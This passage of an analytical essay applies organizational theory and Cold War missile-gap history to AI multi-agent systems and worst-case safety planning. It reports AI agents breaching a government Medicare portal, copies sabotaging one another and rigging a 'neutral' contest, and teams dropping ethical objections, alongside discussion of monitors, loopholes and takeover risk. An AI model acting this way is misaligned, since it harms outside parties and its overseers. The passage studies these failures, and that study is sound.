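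The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get the most views, but the false articles tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

An AI judge scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for ethics, using a scale adapted from the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the software, the researchers directly measured views, costs, false articles and missed sepsis cases. The table shows how much higher or lower the organizations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also includes results for the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

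| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the organizations did better for the client and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap. When the researchers removed every refusal, the single agents' lead on ethics fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the judge's original scale of 1 to 7. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also rated the single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 to the organizations' 0.38. The AI judge gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so it may have exaggerated the gap a little.

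The agents' messages suggest how this happened. A manager split up the work, and its instructions for each part often left out ethics. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections or search the web didn't consider whether the whole plan would hurt anyone, while a single agent could always see the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns, but the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them. When an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it.

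Similar failures appeared in the software teams. In 30 of 50 attempts at the news task, a single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out sensational headlines. The teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50 attempts. In one case, an agent asked a teammate to approve a method that maximized misinformation. The teammate had written a more balanced method but approved this one without comment.

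McKean warned of this kind of failure in 1953, when he wrote that a department can do well by its own measure while harming the firm. Such failures also make a system's output an unreliable guide to the model that produced it. Someone who saw only the final proposals might conclude that a ruthless consultant had written them, although the same model was much more careful when working alone.

The comparison with governments isn't exact, because Allison's organizations often got in the way of national goals, whereas these organizations pursued the client's goal more effectively than a single agent did. If we describe an AI system as an organization, we shouldn't assume that its parts will hold one another back, since they may pursue the objective without keeping one another's scruples.

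### Does the organization chart matter?

Shen and colleagues also created 90 consultancies, each with 3 to 16 agents. Some had a hierarchy, some were flat, and some sent everything through a central agent. The consultancies also differed in the agents' roles and in who could email whom. These differences had little effect on the gap between organizations and single agents, although hierarchies and centralized designs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics.

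The agents' instructions had a clearer effect. Some agents were told to ignore ethics, while the others received benign instructions. Organizations with a larger share of benign instructions scored higher on ethics and lower on business. This suggests that, at least among the designs in the study, what agents are told to care about matters more than who reports to whom. In Allison's terms, the experiment supports looking at what the participants want more than it supports looking at the formal structure.

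A better model can also narrow the gap between organizations and single agents. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for the consultancy and sepsis tasks because the organizations improved much more than the single agents. It didn't shrink for news recommendations, where both improved by the same amount. The researchers conclude that developers need to test groups of agents separately, since good behavior by one agent doesn't guarantee good behavior by a group.

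The effect also depends on the developer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in groups, and GPT-5 Mini worked badly in groups because it often got the email format wrong. The experiments therefore show that organizing agents can make them behave worse, but not that it usually does.

### Teams that work

If groups of agents resemble firms, engineers might learn from research on firms. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can, but warns against copying human organizations too closely. Managers set a firm's goals and contracts provide its incentives, whereas in an AI system the user or provider sets the goals and someone writes a reward function to provide the incentives. Language models also may not stay consistent in their roles during long exchanges.

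In one of their examples, a designer can divide a medical AI system by knowledge, with one agent for each specialty, or by task, with one agent for each step in a fixed procedure. Dividing by knowledge makes it easier to choose the right experts for a case and have them debate, while dividing by task makes it easier to find where something went wrong and to enforce rules.

Xian and colleagues also note that communication gets harder as an organization grows. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, or 45 pairs for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If one agent leads and the rest report to it, a thousand agents need only 999 links, but then everything depends on the leader.

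*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, along with 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. The lead had to split up the work and assign it, but nobody told the agents how to prove the theorem or how else to organize themselves. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

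The earlier proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days, with some direction from a researcher. Anthropic says people wrote no mathematics for it beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces still needed proof.

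For many purposes, we could describe the team of 1,000 as a single actor that wanted to prove a theorem. That works partly because of the task. A computer checked every step, and valid steps fit together no matter who wrote them. Nobody had to weigh one goal against another, and an agent that considered only its own small statement could not harm the rest of the proof. There is no such check on a consultancy's proposal or a country's foreign policy.

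Controls outside the team also contributed to its safety. Each agent worked without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Like a ministry, an organization of agents can look obedient because of the constraints around it.

Other experiments show groups of agents doing worse than a single agent at combining information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favored the wrong option, and each fact that should have settled the matter was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The groups often failed to use information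 their members already had, much as reports of missiles in Cuba took days to reach the people who needed them.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government learned of it in September. This case involves one agent inside a human organization. Allison's three models help separate what the agent did, what the company's routines allowed, and how the disclosure came about.

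The agent had been asked to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent then turned to the Medicare portal, got in early on June 19, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

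The rational-actor model describes the agent's behavior fairly well. The agent had a task, and when one way of doing it failed, it found another. Treating OpenAI as the actor is misleading, because we would then look for a reason the company wanted Medicare data, and there is no sign that it did.

We have to look at the company's routines to explain why the breach was possible and why it went unnoticed for so long. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The company's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) says this review followed a separate incident in July, so whatever checks OpenAI normally made at the time had evidently missed the breach.

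| Stage | Time taken | What seems to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to eight weeks | OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old runs |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | About four weeks | OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first |
| From the email to a government employee reading it | About 36 hours | Staff checked that inbox once a day |
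| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | Nine days | Staff first confirmed the problem, and a weekend intervened |

The second delay is the hardest to explain. A responsible company might wait until it could give a full account, but so might a company hoping to avoid embarrassment. The way OpenAI finally reported the breach doesn't clearly fit either motive. It had no reason to write at all if it wanted to hide the breach, but an inbox for security tips from the public was a strange place to send a careful disclosure to a foreign government.

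An organizational explanation fits this detail better. The email described a "security vulnerability", and security researchers often send such notices when they find a flaw in someone else's software. OpenAI's security team may have treated the breach as another flaw to report, even though its own agent had exploited it. To confirm this, we would need evidence that the team normally handled such findings this way. The evidence about routines is stronger on the Australian side, where the daily inbox check and the steps that followed are on record.

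The governmental-politics model explains less. The released messages show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready. But the messages come from the government's files, so they can't establish whether people inside OpenAI disagreed about when to disclose it, or whose view prevailed. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for both the breach and the company's response, but it doesn't answer those questions either. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

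Better goals might have kept the agent out of the portal, but they would not have helped anyone discover or report the breach, which required changes at the company. The case is also a warning about Drexler's preferred structure, which relies on some part of the organization checking the results. OpenAI did check, but only weeks after the agent had finished its work.

### Are copies of one model really separate?

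Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers produced by training, whereas officials in a ministry have different parents, schools and careers. If the copies all respond to a situation in the same way, it may be a mistake to think of them as an organization.

Copies of an AI system often behave alike. Anthropic asked 30 agents to start building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their version of the code the same name. More than half of another group, asked to make something impressive, chose one of two kinds of program. Agents sharing a system that could run only a limited number of jobs flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

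The similarity between copies of an AI system undermines one of the main advantages of an organization, that one member can catch another's mistake. Suppose an agent proposes something dangerous and each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If they err independently, all three will miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose the reviewers are copies, 10% of dangerous proposals exploit a blind spot they all share, and each copy independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But all three miss the danger about 10% of the time, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly reduce that.

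Copies of a model can share a blind spot without sharing a goal, though. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and sabotaging one another's work. With two older models, the conflict usually ended by force or never ended, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

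Some of those truces resembled the politics Allison described. Copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest to decide which language to use, and one copy looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favor its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

Allison's theory that officials' positions depend on the offices they hold predicted the views of Kennedy's advisers poorly, because they were also influenced by friendships, convictions and past commitments. It worked better for the three copies because they differed in little except their instructions. Similarly, in the AI consultancies, the same model raised ethical concerns in some roles and ignored them in others.

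So shared weights don't turn a group into a single actor when the members get their goals from their instructions. They could if training had given every copy a goal that it kept in every role. Copies with such a goal might recognize it in one another and cooperate, and a copy acting as a reviewer might deliberately approve a dangerous proposal. None of these experiments tested for that, because the researchers gave the agents their goals.

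A developer can also change every copy at once, which no government can do with its officials. The consultancies improved so much this way when Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1, but a bad change would spread just as quickly. Using models from several companies would make shared blind spots less likely. Xian and colleagues note that such models may have complementary skills but different safety standards, so the group might catch more mistakes but also include a member that makes worse ones.

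## Is the ideal maximizer a sound assumption for planning against the worst case?

Current AI systems contradict themselves in some situations and pursue a task relentlessly in others, so the ideal maximizer is only a rough model of them. Safety planners could still use it, just as a locksmith assumes a skilled burglar, because a safeguard that holds against an ideal opponent should also hold against a weaker one.

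### Why assume an ideal opponent?

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on LessWrong, makes this argument most clearly, by comparing alignment with cryptography. Cryptographers ask how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. Few people face such an eavesdropper, but a method that works against one also works in easier cases, while a method that assumes nobody is listening may fail if that assumption is wrong. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy added that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one.

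The post separates this argument from others that people confuse with it. A misaligned AI may search for a way past its safeguards. Suppose the safeguards have ten loopholes and developers close nine. An agent that stumbles into loopholes at random will now get through a tenth as often, but one that searches well enough will find the last one. The training process, however, isn't adversarial, so if a few of the models it could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are.

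Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016) asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the AI would then do harm, they should treat that as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such powers. Similarly, NASA wouldn't accept software that blew up a rocket's engines whenever four planets lined up, however rarely that happened. Yudkowsky would still add locks and monitoring, but only as a second line of defense.

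### Does the protection carry over to a weaker agent?

It depends on how the safeguard works. Some safeguards limit what any agent can do. If every action the agent could take with the safeguard in place has an acceptable result, it doesn't matter whether the agent chooses cleverly, stupidly or at random. Cutting a computer off from the internet is roughly this kind of safeguard.

Other safeguards give the agent a reason to behave well. With these, V(s, a) has to be acceptable only for the action a perfect maximizer would choose, and a less capable agent may choose a different one. In the shutdown example, raising the penalty for resistance to 40 made a perfect maximizer leave the switch alone, but an AI that wrongly estimated the penalty at 5 would still disable the switch.

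An ideal maximizer is the worst possible opponent only if it wants the worst possible result. The zero-sum enemy that Madansky borrowed from game theory does want that, so a plan that is good enough against it is good enough against anyone with the same options. An AI that wants paperclips isn't aiming for the worst result, and a confused AI might cause damage that a paperclip maximizer would avoid as wasteful.

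Yudkowsky's test has a similar limit. It requires an AI to be safe even with unlimited knowledge. A medical AI that would never knowingly give a patient a harmful drug might pass, yet kill someone because of a mistake in an allergy record. The test therefore adds to ordinary checks for mistakes but can't replace them.

### How large was the missile gap?

Nuclear deterrence is a safeguard that works by giving an opponent a reason to hold back. To decide how many weapons it needed, the United States had to estimate what the Soviet Union would have, and its estimates around 1960 were badly wrong.

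The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. That November, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of where that number came from. The Air Force had earlier predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, roughly what it thought an attack on the United States would take. CIA analysts then worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but applied the figure of 500 to missiles.

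Later forecasts came down slowly and then all at once.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | From about 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100, though the Army and Navy said "a few" and the Air Force at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, counted as of September |
| Later analysis | 4 |

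The missile gap favored the United States. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1961) lists 42 American intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 and another 80 missiles on submarines.

### Why were the estimates so high?

Worst-case reasoning was part of the problem. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, points out that until January 1960 the Defense Department used figures for how many missiles the Soviets could build, not how many they probably would. People then compared those figures with the number the United States planned to build.

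Assuming a cunning opponent also made it hard to treat a failure to find missiles as evidence against a large Soviet force. In 1960 analysts from several agencies examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have based missiles, and could confirm only the known test site. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

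But the agencies offered their February 1960 estimate as a realistic forecast, not a worst case. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, as later published by the State Department, calculates that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably let the Soviets severely damage American bomber bases, but concludes that no crash program to build them was under way. The agencies forecast 140 to 200, which was still 35 to 50 times too high.

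They had based it partly on how many missiles Soviet planners would need, the method that Loftus and Marshall criticized three years later. They had also assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy the missile they kept testing. That missile was huge and couldn't stay fueled for long, so the Soviets put it at only one operational site while they developed better missiles.

Building a small force can be a sensible choice for a rational actor. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali says that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend less on the military and more on consumers. The Soviet leadership was discussing collapsing balconies on apartment buildings. Khrushchev hid Soviet weakness by bluffing about missiles. An expected-utility model with the right goals and costs might have predicted a small force, but the Americans assumed that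 the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike.

Organizational interest affected the estimates too. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Their figures were the closest, but low figures also suited their budgets, so this accuracy doesn't prove that they reasoned better. Self-interest explains the CIA's error less easily, because the CIA had no missiles to buy. In August 1960 it expected 400 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, when the actual number of launchers was 91.

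Poor intelligence allowed these disagreements to last. Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, and the flights that did take place missed most of the likely missile sites. The first successful spy satellite flew in August 1960. A year later, after more photographs and reports from a Soviet colonel, every agency except the Air Force accepted a much lower figure. The speed of this change suggests that the error lasted because of ignorance, while the services' interests and assumptions about Soviet aims pushed it upward. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) admits that the estimates contributed to the scare but blames it mainly on Soviet progress and misleading public comparisons, though the CIA had its own reputation to protect.

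RAND's analysts made a subtler mistake when they tested whether a conclusion still held under different assumptions, which they often did and which is normally good practice. They thought the Soviets might have 500 missiles, so they felt cautious when they also tried 150 or 250. But most of them saw only the Air Force's numbers and didn't know that other services expected about 50, so even their lowest case was too high.

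### What did the fear of a missile gap lead the United States to buy?

After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. But by September 1961, McNamara knew that the Soviets had at most about 50 intercontinental missile launchers, and he still recommended a force of 1,887 intercontinental and submarine missiles by 1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. So the false estimate explains some of the early rush, but not the whole buildup.

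McNamara compared the two forces under optimistic, middling and pessimistic assumptions about how many weapons would survive a Soviet attack and reach their targets. Even in the pessimistic case for 1967, both forces would destroy 68% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger force would destroy 99% of bomber bases instead of 81%, but would cost about $10 billion more over five years. McNamara didn't think the gain was worth the money. He limited his caution by asking what each addition to the force would achieve.

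By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. That year McNamara said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". According to Weapons and Warfare, he defended the buildup as insurance because in 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but could have built many more, and nobody in Washington was sure what they intended.

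### What did planning for a deliberate attack leave out?

McNamara's calculations all began with a well-planned and well-executed Soviet attack. That is a reasonable way to test whether a force can retaliate, but it can't reveal the dangers of keeping the force on alert. Under his plan, the number of weapons on alert would triple, from 1,390 in 1961 to 4,180 in 1967.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied those dangers in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some theorists believe that organizations can run hazardous technology very safely if they train people well and install backup systems. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to stop a failure. Sagan found that the record of near misses with nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's view better, even though the first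 view seemed to be supported by the fact that no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident.

Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a missile was about to hit Florida.

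Other dangers came from people trying to do their jobs. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews rushing to ready the first Minuteman missiles worked around safeguards against an unauthorized launch. In California, the Air Force carried out a scheduled missile test from a base where it had just fitted other missiles with nuclear warheads. Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack. This was a dangerous example of Allison's organizational process, since nobody seems to have asked whether a routine that was harmless in peacetime still made sense in a crisis.

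A 1968 accident is especially relevant because it happened during a flight meant as a safeguard. The Air Force worried that a Soviet attack might start by destroying the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so it kept a bomber with nuclear weapons circling nearby to report whether the base was still there. That January the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the loss of both the radar and the bomber would have looked like the attack the flights were meant to detect.

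Planners did give accidents some attention. McNamara's 1961 memorandum mentions that a war might start by accident, and his later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists protection from an accidental launch among five possible purposes of missile defense. In both places, though, accidents are a reason to have more weapons or defenses, rather than a risk such systems might create.

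Sagan's evidence is limited because none of these events caused a war, and nobody can say how close any of them came. A defender of the system could also point out that the officer did stop the fighters in Wisconsin. But the events are still evidence that a plan designed for an intelligent enemy can add to dangers that involve no enemy.

### Dividing a safety budget

Suppose an AI developer can spend a fixed budget on preventing deliberate pursuit of a harmful goal, spend it on preventing accidents, or split it equally between the two. All the numbers here are made up. If a danger arises, safeguards against it fail 10% of the time with the whole budget, 30% with half, and always with nothing. The last three columns give the expected loss under each plan.

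| Case | Deliberate pursuit (chance, loss) | Accident (chance, loss) | All on deliberate pursuit | Even split | All on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 1,000 | 20%, 100 | 30 | 36 | 102 |
| B | 1%, 1,000 | 20%, 100 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 0.1%, 1,000 | 20%, 100 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 3 |
| D | 0.1%, 100,000 | 20%, 100 | 30 | 36 | 102 |
| E | 0.1%, 100,000 | 20%, 500 | 110 | 60 | 110 |

In case B, for example, the even split has an expected loss of 0.3 × (0.01 × 1,000) + 0.3 × (0.2 × 100) = 9. More generally, let D and A be the expected losses from deliberate pursuit and accidents with no safeguards. Spending everything on safeguards against deliberate pursuit leaves an expected loss of 0.1D + A, while the even split leaves 0.3D + 0.3A, so the even split is worse only if D is more than 3.5 times A.

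A planner who follows a worst-case rule assumes that the more damaging danger is certain to arise, and so spends everything on guarding against deliberate pursuit in all five cases. That is the right choice in A and D. In B it more than doubles the expected loss compared with the split, and in C the planner would do almost seven times better by spending everything on guarding against accidents.

The table also assumes that preventing one danger doesn't affect the other, which wasn't true at Thule. Suppose that in case A, spending the whole budget on preventing deliberate pursuit raises the chance of an accident from 20% to 30%, and spending half raises it to 25%. The expected loss becomes 40 with the whole budget and 37.5 with the split, so the split is now better.

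### Does irreversible loss justify planning for the worst?

Case D is the strongest reply to this argument. If an AI could permanently take control from people, the loss might be so large that even a 0.1% chance of it deserves most of the budget. Underestimating an ordinary danger is less serious because people can correct their mistake. McNamara could risk rejecting the larger missile force partly because he expected to notice a Soviet buildup in time, and the United States could add Minuteman missiles in about 26 months. Developers who lost control of a very capable AI might never regain it.

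This is a good reason to give deliberate pursuit a lot of weight, but it still depends on probabilities. If a large enough loss could justify any expense, however unlikely the loss was, a planner could always imagine something worse and would never know when to stop. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* suggests one limit. If the chance of success, P, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research advances, a small advance raises P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. The same work is then about 25 times as useful at even odds as at either extreme.

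Overestimating an opponent is also risky, because a country that prepares for a ruthless aggressor can look like one. McNamara warned that trying to build a force able to disarm the Soviet Union would risk provoking an arms race. Naftali says Russian records make clear that the Soviets weren't seeking a first-strike capability and feared an American attack. The officials Hines interviewed recalled much the same.

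Accidents can also cause irreversible losses. In case E, about one accident in 250 is as bad as the deliberate catastrophe, which raises the average accident loss from 100 to about 500. The even split is then clearly the best plan. The phrase "worst case" can hide this because it may mean the worst outcome or the worst opponent. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses it for the outcome and recommends looking for measures that make especially bad outcomes less likely, without specifying how they might come about.

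An agent that falls short of the ideal can misread a situation, carry out only half a plan, or fail to notice that its task has changed. A perfect maximizer with accurate information does none of these things, so a planner who considers only that agent would put the chance of an accident at zero. In the results on error-incoherence, inconsistency often caused much of a model's error, which suggests that ignoring accidents would be a mistake for AI systems like today's.

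A developer can avoid some of the tradeoff by choosing safeguards that work whatever causes the failure. In the budget example, a measure that cut the failure rate for each danger to 20% would beat all three plans in every case but C. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, cutting off internet access would have protected real people whether Mythos 5 was knowingly putting its task first or had convinced itself that the people were simulated.
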